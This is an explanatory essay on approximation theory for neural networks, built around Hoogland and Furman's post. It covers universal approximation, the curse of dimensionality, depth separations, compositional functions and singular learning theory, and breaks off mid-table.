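# Hoogland and Furman's "Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap"

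## What does the post ask, and why does it find universal approximation unhelpful?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, such as photographs with their labels. The examples follow some rule, called the target function, that takes each input to its correct output. Approximation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how closely one kind of function can match another, and how large it has to be to do so.

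*Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* is an essay on that theory by Jesse Hoogland and Zach Furman. It appeared in the first half of 2023 on LessWrong, a forum whose users have long discussed the risks of AI. They wrote it in the winter 2022 cohort of the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program (SERI MATS), which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers. Evan Hubinger was their mentor. They planned the essay as the first in a series, with later posts on generalization and optimization.

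Hoogland and Furman ask what makes neural networks good at modelling the world. A common answer is that networks are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Hoogland and Furman find this answer unhelpful because many other kinds of function can do the same and because the guarantee doesn't specify how large the network must be.

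### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose the rule to be learned is y = x² for x between 0 and 1, and the only available models are straight lines. These lines are the model class, the set of all functions that the architecture can compute as its weights vary. The best line, y = x − 1/8, is still off by 1/8 at both ends and in the middle. This error is the approximation error, and no amount of data or training removes it.

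Now suppose the learner sees only two points of the curve, at x = 0 and x = 1/2. The line y = x/2 passes through both, so its error on the training data is zero, but at x = 1 it gives 1/2 instead of 1. The generalization error is the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. Training can also stop too early, say at the flat line y = 0, which misses the second point by 1/4 although another line hits both. This shortfall is the optimization error.

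Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give the general version. Write L(f) for a model's average loss on fresh data, L̂(f) for its average loss on the training data, and L* for the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. Then:

- Approximation error is the lowest L(f) in the model class, minus L*.
- Statistical error is the largest difference between L(f) and L̂(f) anywhere in the model class. It is a worst-case version of the generalization error.
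- Optimization error is L̂ of the trained model, minus the lowest L̂ in the model class.

The trained model's loss exceeds L* by at most the approximation error, plus twice the statistical error, plus the optimization error. This division is standard, and Petersen and Zech (2025) organize their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* around it. Hoogland and Furman begin with approximation because reducing the other two errors helps little if the approximation error is large. With a linear model, for example, perfect training on unlimited data would still give only the best straight line.

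### The universal approximation theorem

The oldest result of this kind is about polynomials. In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved that for every continuous function f on a closed interval and every tolerance ε > 0, some polynomial stays within ε of f at every point of the interval. About half a century later, Marshall Stone identified the properties of polynomials that the proof needs. The same result holds for any family of continuous functions on a closed and bounded region if sums, multiples and products of members are also members, if at each point some member is non-zero, and if for any two points some member takes different values there.

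The version for neural networks concerns a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed curve σ, the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for every continuous target on a closed and bounded region and every ε > 0, there are a number m and weights that keep the network within ε of the target everywhere in the region. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved this for continuous sigmoidal activations, which are S-shaped curves that climb from 0 to 1. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White reached a similar result in the same year using Stone's theorem. As Hutter explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, the condition that σ is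 not a polynomial is also necessary, because if σ is a polynomial, the network can only be a polynomial of the same degree or lower.

Hoogland and Furman slightly oversimplify this history. They write that infinite-width sigmoidal networks satisfy the conditions of Stone's theorem, but they fail the condition on products, because a product of two sums of sigmoids is not in general another sum of sigmoids. The proofs therefore apply the theorem indirectly. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, starts with networks with exponential activations, whose products have the same form because eᵃ times eᵇ is eᵃ⁺ᵇ. Stone's theorem covers those networks, and a sum of sigmoids can then approximate each exponential, so the conclusion still holds for sigmoidal networks. Each approximation needs only a finite network, though no single width is enough for every target and tolerance.

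### Polynomials and lookup tables can do it too

Universal approximation is not enough to explain the success of neural networks, because other methods have the same property. Polynomials were proved to have it in 1885, and Hoogland and Furman add Gaussian processes (a statistical method for fitting curves) and lookup tables. Sutherland adds decision trees, and remarks that nobody claims decision trees can do anything, though this is as true of them as of neural networks.

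In the simplest proof, the network is universal because it works almost literally as a lookup table, the thing that was supposed to be less impressive. The target is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that changes by at most M per unit of distance. The proof cuts the interval into M/ε pieces and gives each piece one hidden unit, which switches on at the left edge of its piece and adds the change in the target since the previous edge. The network then stores one value per piece, and its error is at most ε. With several inputs, the pieces become the cells of a grid, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the result as essentially a lookup table.

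Universality also has a drawback. A universal class of yes/no classifiers can fit any labelling of any finite set of points, so, as Sutherland notes, no sample size fixed in advance can guarantee good predictions for every possible source of data.

### What approximation costs

Approximation with a grid is resource-intensive because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. With cells of side 0.1, two inputs need 10² = 100 cells. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a grid with one input per pixel needs 10^784 cells.

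Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2^784 possible images, and specifying an arbitrary yes/no function takes one bit for each. That is about 10^236 bits, which Hoogland and Furman point out is more than the observable universe contains. The number is so large because the network must be able to match any target function on every possible image. Fitting only the data people have takes far less. By Hutter's count, 360 hidden units are enough to classify all 70,000 MNIST images perfectly.

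The natural next step is to promise less. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considers only targets that do not oscillate too much. A Fourier transform splits a function into waves of different frequencies. Multiply the strength of each wave by its frequency, add up the results, and the total is a constant C, now known as the Barron norm. On a ball of radius r, some network with n sigmoidal hidden units then has

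average squared error ≤ (2rC)²/n

The proof works by writing the target as an average over infinitely many hidden units and then drawing n of them at random. The error of a random sample shrinks as 1/n regardless of the number of inputs, just as an opinion poll's margin of error does not depend on the size of the country.

This result partly answers the complaint about polynomials. Barron also proves a lower bound for methods that add up n functions chosen in advance, such as polynomials up to a fixed degree. In the worst case, their squared error falls no faster than (1/n)^(2/d), where d is the number of inputs. By the bound for networks, cutting the squared error tenfold takes ten times as many units. With 784 inputs, it would take about 10^392 times as many fixed functions. So networks have a provable advantage over some other universal approximators, because training can adjust the hidden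 units to suit the target. Hoogland and Furman leave out this half of Barron's paper.

They do raise the obvious worry about C. If it grows exponentially with the number of inputs, the curse has merely moved from the exponent into the constant, and they state that it does grow that way. Barron's own account is more qualified. He warns that C is often exponentially large, and that having many bounded derivatives does not prevent it. But he also lists a good many functions for which it stays modest:

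| Target function | Size of C |
|---|---|
| Gaussian bell curve in d dimensions | at most √d |
| Smooth function that varies along one direction only | does not depend on d |
| Comparison of two d-bit whole numbers | at most 2πd(d + 1) |
| Decision tree on d yes/no inputs | at most πd times the number of nodes |
| Functions of distance from the origin, in general | typically exponential in d |

For the bell curve on 784-pixel images, C is at most 28. The images fit inside a ball of radius 28, so the bound guarantees a squared error of 0.01 with about 250 million hidden units, which is a lot for one bell curve but far fewer than 10^784. The post's claim therefore holds for the class as a whole but fails for many functions in it. These exceptions arguably support the post's larger argument, since they need far fewer units because they have structure. Barron suggests that his bound may suit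 scientific and engineering functions because people often build them by combining simpler ones.

Other theorems assume only that the target has a certain number of derivatives, and they clearly show the curse of dimensionality. Hrushikesh Mhaskar in 1996 and Pinkus in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (1999) consider targets with d inputs and s bounded derivatives. One hidden layer with a smooth activation needs about ε^(-d/s) units to reach error ε. With 784 inputs, one derivative and ε = 0.1, that is again 10^784 units. Smoother targets need fewer units, but a target would need 196 bounded derivatives to reduce the number to 10,000, even ignoring constant factors that depend on d and s.

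### Does depth remove the curse?

Modern networks have many layers, and most of the results so far concern networks with one. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, worked out how much extra layers help in approximating the same smooth targets. ReLU is the activation that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces. Yarotsky first approximates the curve x² with such pieces. A small group of units computes a function whose graph is a single triangular tooth. Applying that function again to its own output doubles the number of teeth each time, and subtracting suitably scaled rows of teeth from the line y = x brings it closer to x². Each repetition cuts the error to a quarter, so after four the error is below 0.001.

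A network that can square can also multiply, since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), and so it can compute polynomials. Yarotsky then lays a grid over the inputs and fits a small polynomial near each grid point. This requires a depth of only about ln(1/ε), which grows very slowly as ε shrinks. But it still takes about ε^(-d/s) times ln(1/ε) weights, because the grid has about ε^(-d/s) points.

A 1989 theorem by DeVore, Howard and Micchelli appears to rule out a cleverer construction that avoids the grid. Any method with fewer than roughly ε^(-d/s) parameters must fail on some target in the class, provided the parameters depend continuously on the target, so that a slight change in the target requires only a slight change in the weights. Without this condition, a method could use fewer parameters by packing several numbers into one. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324,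 from which both can be recovered.

Hutter describes an extreme case of such cheating. With a specially designed activation function, a network with two hidden layers and a fixed number of units, just under five million for 784 inputs, can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. The activation curve contains an endless list of polynomials stitched together, and a weight picks one out by its position in the list, so greater accuracy requires more digits in each weight instead of more weights. Hutter considers it a minimal requirement for any trainable network that the weights vary continuously with the function they represent. Training moves the weights in small steps, but in the stitched network two nearly identical functions can have weights that are arbitrarily far apart. This argument is reasonable, but it is not a theorem about the weights that training finds.

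For ordinary ReLU networks, Yarotsky drops the continuity condition and still proves that some targets need about ε^(-d/(2s)) weights. If the depth grows only logarithmically, as in his own construction, the requirement returns to nearly ε^(-d/s). According to *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov--Arnold superposition theorem* (2019), he showed in 2018 that networks whose depth grows in proportion to their number of weights W reach an error of order W^(-2/d) on targets with a bounded rate of change, which matches the lower bound. Giving up continuity thus halves the exponent, but with 784 inputs and an error of 0.1, even very deep networks can still need about 10^392 weights, down from 10^784.

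Research since 2023 has not overturned this. The sharpest rate that Jiao and colleagues report for targets of this kind, in terms of both width and depth, still has the number of inputs in the denominator of the exponent. The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Under the classical rate for such targets, cutting the squared error tenfold with 784 inputs would take about 10^393 times as many examples. Zhao attributes the problem to continuity itself, which lets a function behave differently in every small region. Like Hoogland and Furman, he looks for a solution in further assumptions about the target.

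### Why the lunch is cheap

The title refers to the no free lunch theorem, a result about learning and search. In the learning version, every method does equally well on inputs it has not seen, when performance is averaged over all possible target functions.

For example, two yes/no inputs can take four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions that assign a yes or no to each combination. If a learner is given the correct answers for three of the four combinations, exactly two of the 16 functions fit those answers, and they give different answers for the fourth. Any prediction for the fourth is therefore right for one function and wrong for the other, so no method beats a coin toss on average.

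Now suppose the answer is known to depend on at most one of the two inputs. Only six functions remain: always yes, always no, and each input either copied or reversed. Any three answers tell these six apart, so the learner always gets the fourth right. But it will get some other functions wrong. If the true function is "yes only if both inputs are yes" and the learner sees the three cases where the answer is no, it will wrongly predict no for the fourth. When Hoogland and Furman write that "The lunch ain't free, but it sure is cheap," they are describing this tradeoff.

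Hoogland and Furman use the no-free-lunch theorem only by analogy. The theorem is about predicting what one has not seen, whereas in approximation the whole target is known and the only question is how large a model must be to match it. A large enough lookup table matches every target perfectly, so averaging over problems does not lower its performance. A simple counting argument would serve them better, and their MNIST calculation already contains it. With k bits one can specify at most 2^k functions, and there are 2^(2^d) yes/no functions of d yes/no inputs. Most of those functions therefore need about 2^d bits under any scheme, whether a network, a polynomial or a table. A scheme can describe only a small minority of targets with far fewer bits, and it is useful if the targets people care about fall in that minority.

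A reader asked in the comments what "no-free-lunch-y effects" meant. The reply quoted the no-free-lunch theorem in its search form, which is about optimization algorithms averaged over all problems, and then applied it to model classes. According to the reply, if the set of possible targets is very large, one model class can hardly do much better than another, while a smaller set of targets and a big enough model class "might have better luck." The theorem does not justify the step from algorithms to model classes, though the counting argument supports much the same conclusion. Hoogland and Furman propose that the small set of targets found in the real world consists of functions that are smooth and that break down into steps.

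## What makes real-world functions cheap for neural networks to represent?

Hoogland and Furman propose two properties that make real-world functions easy for neural networks to represent. The first is smoothness, which means that the output changes slowly as the inputs change. The second is that the function breaks down into a sequence of steps, each involving only a few quantities. Any network can benefit from smoothness, but only a deep one can carry out a long sequence of steps.

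### Slowly varying functions

With one input, the graph of a ReLU network is made of straight pieces, and each unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one bend. The number of units needed to approximate a curve therefore depends on how many straight pieces it takes to follow it. For a sine wave of height 1, about four pieces per cycle keep the error below 0.1: a rising line, a flat top, a falling line and a flat bottom. Fifty cycles therefore take about 200 pieces.

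Hoogland and Furman argue that the slow patterns are usually the ones that matter. People care about the large-scale properties of a gas and the long-term trend of the stock market, and rarely about the jitter in either. In a footnote, they admit that real-world functions also contain meaningful oscillations, and that sinusoids might then be more efficient than networks. They also write that high-frequency targets require exponentially many neurons, which is an overstatement. In the example above, the number of neurons grows only in proportion to the frequency. With many inputs, Barron's bound for a single wave grows with the square of its frequency.

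Most of the evidence Hoogland and Furman cite is about training. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network, 256 units wide, on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. They measured how much of each wave the network had reproduced as training went on, and found that it fitted the slow waves first. This happened both when all the waves were equally strong and when the fastest was ten times as strong as the slowest, although fitting the fast waves would then have reduced the error most. They called this tendency spectral bias.

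In a second experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits from two classes with a wave added to the labels, then scored it on separate images with the true labels. A slow wave damaged performance, but a fast one hardly changed the best score because the network learned the true labels before it learned the wave.

*Spectral methods* (2026) explains why this happens, but only "for certain situations". In some kinds of network, the error at frequency k shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλₖt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λₖ is a number that gets smaller as the frequency rises. If λₖ is a tenth as large, the network takes ten times as long to learn that frequency.

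The network in the sine-wave experiment was large enough to represent all ten waves from the start, and the waves differed only in when it learned them. So spectral bias doesn't show that slow functions need smaller networks, though it may well help networks ignore noise and so predict better on new data.

Hoogland and Furman cite an experiment that poses a difficulty for their own explanation. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022), Hong and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and tracked the frequencies 1, 3 and 5. Networks with ReLU or tanh (an S-shaped curve) showed spectral bias. Networks with a hat function, which rises in a straight line to a peak and falls back to zero, did not. Yet three ReLU units add up to one hat, and on a bounded region one wide hat can replace a ReLU, so ReLU and hat networks can represent the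 same functions with similar numbers of units. They differ in how they train, so spectral bias has more to do with optimization than with approximation.

Hoogland and Furman mention two further problems. First, Tancik and colleagues removed the bias in 2020 by encoding the inputs as sinusoids, and both they and Hong's group reported better results on some image tasks without it. Second, the bias also appears in shallow networks, so it cannot explain why depth helps. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists formal proofs of the bias for very wide two-layer networks.

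Later work suggests that the activation function is not the only cause of spectral bias. *FreIE* (2025) found the bias in both linear and nonlinear time-series models, and changing the activation function did little to reduce it. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) describes a systematic study by Khodakarami and colleagues of networks for physics problems, which found that the architecture, activation, loss and optimizer interact to produce the bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) still treats the bias as a partial explanation of why deep networks generalize well on natural data, which has most of its energy in low frequencies. Hoogland and Furman similarly concluded in 2023 that smoothness may be necessary for the success of deep networks but is not enough to explain it.

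### Functions built from steps

Hoogland and Furman use addition as their example of a step-by-step function. Someone who has memorized how to add two numbers can add a long list by repeating the same step. This shows how structure saves memory, but it is a poor example of why depth helps, because a single unit already computes a weighted sum of all its inputs. In *Why and When Can Deep*, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) point out that addition gives deep networks no advantage, and they use multiplication as their standard example.

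A depth separation is a proof that some function is cheap for a deep network and exponentially expensive for a shallow one. The best-known comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It starts with the tent map T, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. On this interval two ReLU units are enough to compute it:

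T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

Yarotsky's construction applies the tent function T to its own output, and each further application doubles the number of teeth. The output of the first T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the second T produces one complete tent during the rise and another during the fall. A single tent has two straight pieces, so k applications of T produce a sawtooth with 2^k straight pieces.

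A deep network can produce a curve with 2^k straight pieces using k layers of two units, or 2k units in total. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 2^k − 1 units, because the curve has 2^k − 1 bends and each unit adds at most one. For k = 20, the deep network uses 40 units, while the shallow one needs at least 1,048,575.

A shallow network needs many units even to copy the sawtooth roughly. Telgarsky takes 2^k evenly spaced points with labels that alternate between 0 and 1, as the sawtooth does. A function with p straight pieces crosses the level ½ fewer than 2p times, so it splits the points into at most 2p runs and gives every point in a run the same label. In any run of three or more points, at least a third of the labels are wrong. The share of wrong labels across all the points is therefore at least (2^k − 4p)/(3·2^k). With k = 20, a single hidden layer of 100,000 units mislabels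 more than 20% of the points, while the 40-unit deep network labels them all correctly.

The same reasoning applies at any depth, since l layers of m units produce at most (2m)^l pieces. Adding units increases the base, and adding layers increases the exponent. Until recently, exponential separations compared either two hidden layers with one, or a fixed shallow depth with a depth that grew with the problem. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) establishes an exponential hierarchy across depths.

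The sawtooth has only one input, whereas the curse of dimensionality concerns functions with many. For these, Poggio and colleagues study compositional functions, which chain together small functions of a few inputs each. Their main example combines eight inputs in pairs:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

A shallow network needs about ε^(−d/s) units to approximate a general smooth function, where ε is the error, d is the number of inputs and s is the number of bounded derivatives. With eight inputs, one bounded derivative and an error of 0.1, that is 10^8 units. If the function is built from two-input functions arranged in a binary tree, a deep network with the same tree shape only has to approximate those seven functions. By the same formula, each takes about 0.1^(−2), or 100 units, so the total is about 700, up to constant factors.

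With 784 inputs, as in an MNIST image, a tree of pairs would need about 78,000 units instead of 10^784. The constant factors can be large, however, because errors made low in the tree may grow on the way up. Poggio (2025) bounds this growth in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*. If every step can double the errors it receives, the tree's ten levels can multiply them by about a thousand. Each step then needs about a million times as many units to compensate, which brings the total to roughly 10^11, still far fewer than 10^784.

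The 10^8 in the eight-input example is the worst case for smooth functions in general, and much smaller shallow networks can represent some tree-shaped functions. For example, the product of eight numbers that are each 1 or −1 fits the tree, but it depends only on how many of the numbers are −1, so one hidden layer of eight units can compute it. Compositional structure guarantees that a suitable deep network can be small, but a small shallow network may work too.

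### Sequential and parallel computation

Hoogland and Furman compare a network's depth to computing time and its width to the number of processors. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the input. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve together in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many by handling their tasks in turn, and the total time is still polynomial. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, because they require steps that depend on the results of earlier ones.

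The analogy would explain an asymmetry in the literature. Lu and colleagues proved in 2017 that there is a penalty for making networks very narrow, but their bound is polynomial, whereas the penalty for making networks shallow can be exponential.

In a footnote, Hoogland and Furman suggest that two classes from circuit complexity may be a better match for shallow and deep networks, and explain that they use NC and P to avoid a detour. The suggestion is sensible because NC lets the number of sequential steps grow with the input, while a shallow network has a fixed number of layers. A shallow network more closely resembles TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough and 0 otherwise.

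As of August 2026, nobody had proved that NC and P differ, at least for circuits. Such a proof would also have settled an easier question, which *Every Layer Counts* describes as open: whether threshold circuits of polynomial depth can do anything that constant-depth ones cannot.

Separations such as Telgarsky's need no unproved assumption, but they rely on real numbers with unlimited precision. For example, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) constructs functions of n yes/no inputs that a network of constant width and depth n + 1 computes exactly. A network of depth d and width w can compute them exactly only if w^d is at least of order 2^n. But if the output is rounded, even extremely finely, a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute it. So the analogy with P and NC helps to picture what depth might do, but the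 known separations are not evidence that NC and P differ.

### Are the separating functions artificial?

Hoogland and Furman concede that most depth separations are too specific to reveal much about realistic targets. The sawtooth is an especially odd example because its slope doubles with every application of the tent map, reaching about a million at k = 20. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures complexity by the size of the weights instead of the number of units, and by that measure the sawtooth is exponentially complex at every depth.

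In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2025) prove an exponential separation between one and two hidden layers for a much better-behaved function. Its rate of change stays bounded as the number of inputs grows, the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and the required accuracy is constant. In earlier proofs, at least one of these requirements had to become more demanding as the number of inputs grew. The result relies on the mild assumption that the shallower network's weights are at most exponentially large.

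This answers the objection that separations need wildly oscillating targets, but only for the step from one hidden layer to two. Extending the result to deeper networks may be very hard. According to *Every Layer Counts*, an exponential separation from depth four or more, under certain regularity conditions on the target, would imply a similar separation for threshold circuits. Krishnan and Mossel report that a separation for those circuits has been proved only between depths two and three.

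### Can networks learn what they can express?

Even if a small network can represent a function, training may not find it. Hoogland and Furman cite a 2019 paper by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz on fractal-like functions that deep networks can represent efficiently but do not learn in practice. They also cite Hanin and Rolnick, who found in the same year that ReLU networks typically have far fewer linear pieces than the maximum their size allows. So training is unlikely to produce anything like the 20-layer sawtooth.

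They reply that fractal targets are a kind of cheating, because these functions have few inputs and make up for it with ever finer detail. They think the real benefit of depth comes with functions of many inputs. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that networks learn those functions either.

Later theorems partly fill the gap. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, compare networks of unlimited width that fit the data while keeping the weights small. For some targets, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables with one hidden layer but only polynomially with two. They also prove that any target that is easy to learn with one hidden layer is also easy with two. These results assume that training finds the best tradeoff between fit and weight size, so they concern generalization,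 not optimization. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves a separation in learning itself, for a family called deep quadratic functions.

Compositional structure lets a small network represent a function, but it may not make the function learnable, whatever the architecture. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) applies a 1986 theorem by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali to compositional functions. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography depends), then no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. Small circuits are compositional, so no efficient algorithm can learn every compositional function either.

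Some compositional functions are still easy to learn. In a staircase function, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each term adds one input to the term before it, and a network can learn the terms in order. Training on intermediate results also helps. Danhofer and colleagues argue that a model can learn any efficiently computable function if it has training data for each of that function's small component functions. They conjecture that this is why language models reason better when they write out their steps.

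### Is the world compositional?

Hoogland and Furman raise the most serious objection themselves. The claim that these toy functions resemble real ones, they write, rests on "forcing opportunistic assumptions onto the real-world." Two arguments are meant to give this claim a firmer basis.

One argument that real-world functions have compositional structure comes from physics. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in 2017 that the laws of nature mostly involve interactions between a few nearby quantities, and that natural processes produce data through a series of simple steps. A galaxy or a photograph of a cat is the result of such a series, and a deep network can work back through it one layer at a time. This makes compositional structure plausible, though Poggio and colleagues considered arguments of this type not yet rigorous.

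Poggio has more recently argued that every efficiently computable function is compositional. Suppose a computer can evaluate a function in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the length of the input. Each step changes a small part of the machine's memory and depends on only a few symbols, so Poggio writes the whole run as a circuit, with a layer of gates for each step and at most three inputs per gate. A few units can replace each gate. For inputs of 0 and 1, for example, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". The result is a deep network of polynomial size. In the draft book *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, Poggio (2026) calls compositional structure a logical inevitability.

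The proof is sound but close to a tautology, since a function that takes few steps to compute must break down into few steps. One heading in the lectures describes the existence of small circuits as "tautological". Still, the argument replaces a vague assumption about the world with a precise one, that the functions people care about are efficiently computable. This is easy to believe of tasks such as recognizing a face, which human brains do in a fraction of a second. The assumption also excludes almost all Boolean functions, because they are not efficiently computable.

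Still, the class is too broad to explain the success of neural networks. It includes encryption schemes, which nobody expects a network to learn from examples. Any system that can chain small steps, including Boolean circuits and ordinary computer programs, can also represent the real-world functions in this class compactly (a comparison Furman took up in 2026). Hoogland and Furman object that universal approximation fails to distinguish networks from other model classes, and the same objection applies here.

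Other kinds of structure could also overcome the curse of dimensionality. Danhofer and colleagues discuss whether real data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of inputs. For instance, photographs of one object from every angle vary in only a few ways despite their many pixels. They argue that this does not explain how a network learns the map from pixels to that surface, and they accept that both kinds of structure may be needed.

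Experiments can test the assumption more directly. Poggio and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In convolutional networks, each unit sees only a small patch of the layer below, and all patches normally share weights. Networks with local patches clearly outperformed fully connected ones, even without shared weights. Image recognition thus seems to have the local, layered structure that the theory requires. The evidence for language is thinner. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that the model represented Texas internally as an intermediate step towards the answer, Austin.

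## Does singular learning theory explain the generalization that the post leaves open?

The post gives a reason why networks of reasonable size can represent real-world functions, but not why a network trained on limited examples does well on new ones. Hoogland and Furman end by promising a "thermodynamics of learning". Thermodynamics describes a gas without tracking each molecule, by grouping together microscopic arrangements that have the same temperature and pressure. Hoogland and Furman expect that dividing a model class into subclasses in a similar way will improve bounds on generalization error.

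Hoogland carried out this plan in a follow-up of 30 November 2023, *Generalization, from thermodynamics to statistical physics*. It relies on singular learning theory, which the post does not use. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models in which different weights can give the same function. The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive.

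### Networks can memorize noise

The follow-up starts from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave every image in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained standard networks on the result. A network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.78% on the test images, no better than guessing among ten classes. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, the network again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

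Common techniques for preventing overfitting do not explain the difference. When Zhang and colleagues added two of them, random image cropping and a penalty on large weights, test accuracy on the true labels rose only to 89.05%. Another network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels in 1,000 categories.

These results undermine the classical way of bounding generalization error, which depends on how well a model class can fit noise. One measure of this, Rademacher complexity, is how closely the best model in the class can match random labels of +1 or −1 on the training inputs. It is close to 0 if the class cannot fit noise and 1 if it can fit any labelling. At 1, the bound guarantees only that the test error is at most 100%. The bound is this weak because it must hold for every network in the class, including those that have memorized noise.

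### Whole classes, single models and subclasses

Theorists responded by measuring the complexity of single models, usually by how much a small disturbance affects them. For example, flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, should generalize well. But doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes the flatness without changing the function. Hoogland cites a 2023 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which even measures that correct for such rescaling correlated poorly with generalization in transformers, and sometimes negatively. Even on MNIST, the best bounds at the time were about ten times the error of good networks.

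In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in principle to measures of a single model's simplicity. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a model class to good generalization, but no theorem does this for a single model. Sterkenburg et al. argue that using the word "simplicity" for a single model therefore makes an unproved assumption look like a familiar principle.

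Hoogland instead proposes measuring the complexity of subclasses. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a classical precedent called structural risk minimization. A statistician lists model classes of increasing complexity and selects the model with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for the complexity of its class. The statistician has to choose the classes and add the penalty, whereas according to Hoogland, a Bayesian learner with a singular model applies such a penalty automatically.

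### What makes a network singular?

A setting of the weights is singular if moving them in some direction leaves the network's output unchanged, at least to first order. Take a ReLU unit that reads the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, each between 0 and 1. If its incoming weights are all below 1 and its constant is −1,000, the weighted sum never rises above −216. The unit, called a dead neuron, then always outputs zero, and the network behaves like a smaller one without it. In a network with one output, the unit has 784 incoming weights, one constant and one outgoing weight, and small changes to any of these 786 numbers don't affect the function.

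Every ReLU network is singular because its weights can be rescaled without changing the function it computes, but this symmetry exists almost everywhere in weight space, so it does little to favour one solution over another. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, explains that the interesting symmetries are those that differ between regions of weight space, because they reflect different ways of modelling the data.

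The learning coefficient λ measures this freedom by volume. Near a solution, the share of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ. In a model with d weights and no free directions, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the solution. These low-loss settings then fill a ball with radius proportional to √ε and volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Thus 786 ordinary weights add 393 to λ, while the 786 numbers in the dead neuron add nothing.

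### The free energy formula

The free energy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a Bayesian learner assigns to the data. For a subclass of weights and a large number n of samples, Watanabe's formula is

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss of the best weights in the subclass and log is the natural logarithm. The first term measures how well the subclass fits the data. The second comes from the volume rule, because n samples can detect differences in loss of about 1/n. Only a share of about (1/n)^λ of the weights fits nearly as well as the best, and the negative logarithm of that share is λ log n.

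The formula also gives the expected Bayes generalization error, which measures how far the learner's predictions are from the true probabilities, not the gap between training and test error. If the model class contains the truth, this error is the amount by which one more sample raises the second term, or about λ/n. With λ = 5 and 1,000 samples, it is about 0.005. Most complexity measures give only an upper bound on the error, but here the error approaches λ/n as n grows.

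The figure λ/n applies to a learner that averages its predictions over all weights. Hoogland notes that a trained network is more like a single random draw from the Bayesian posterior over weights. For such a draw, the expected error is (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation, about which much less is known.

To compare two subclasses using the formula, suppose that A has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, while B fits better but is more complex, with L = 0.05 and λ = 50.

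| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
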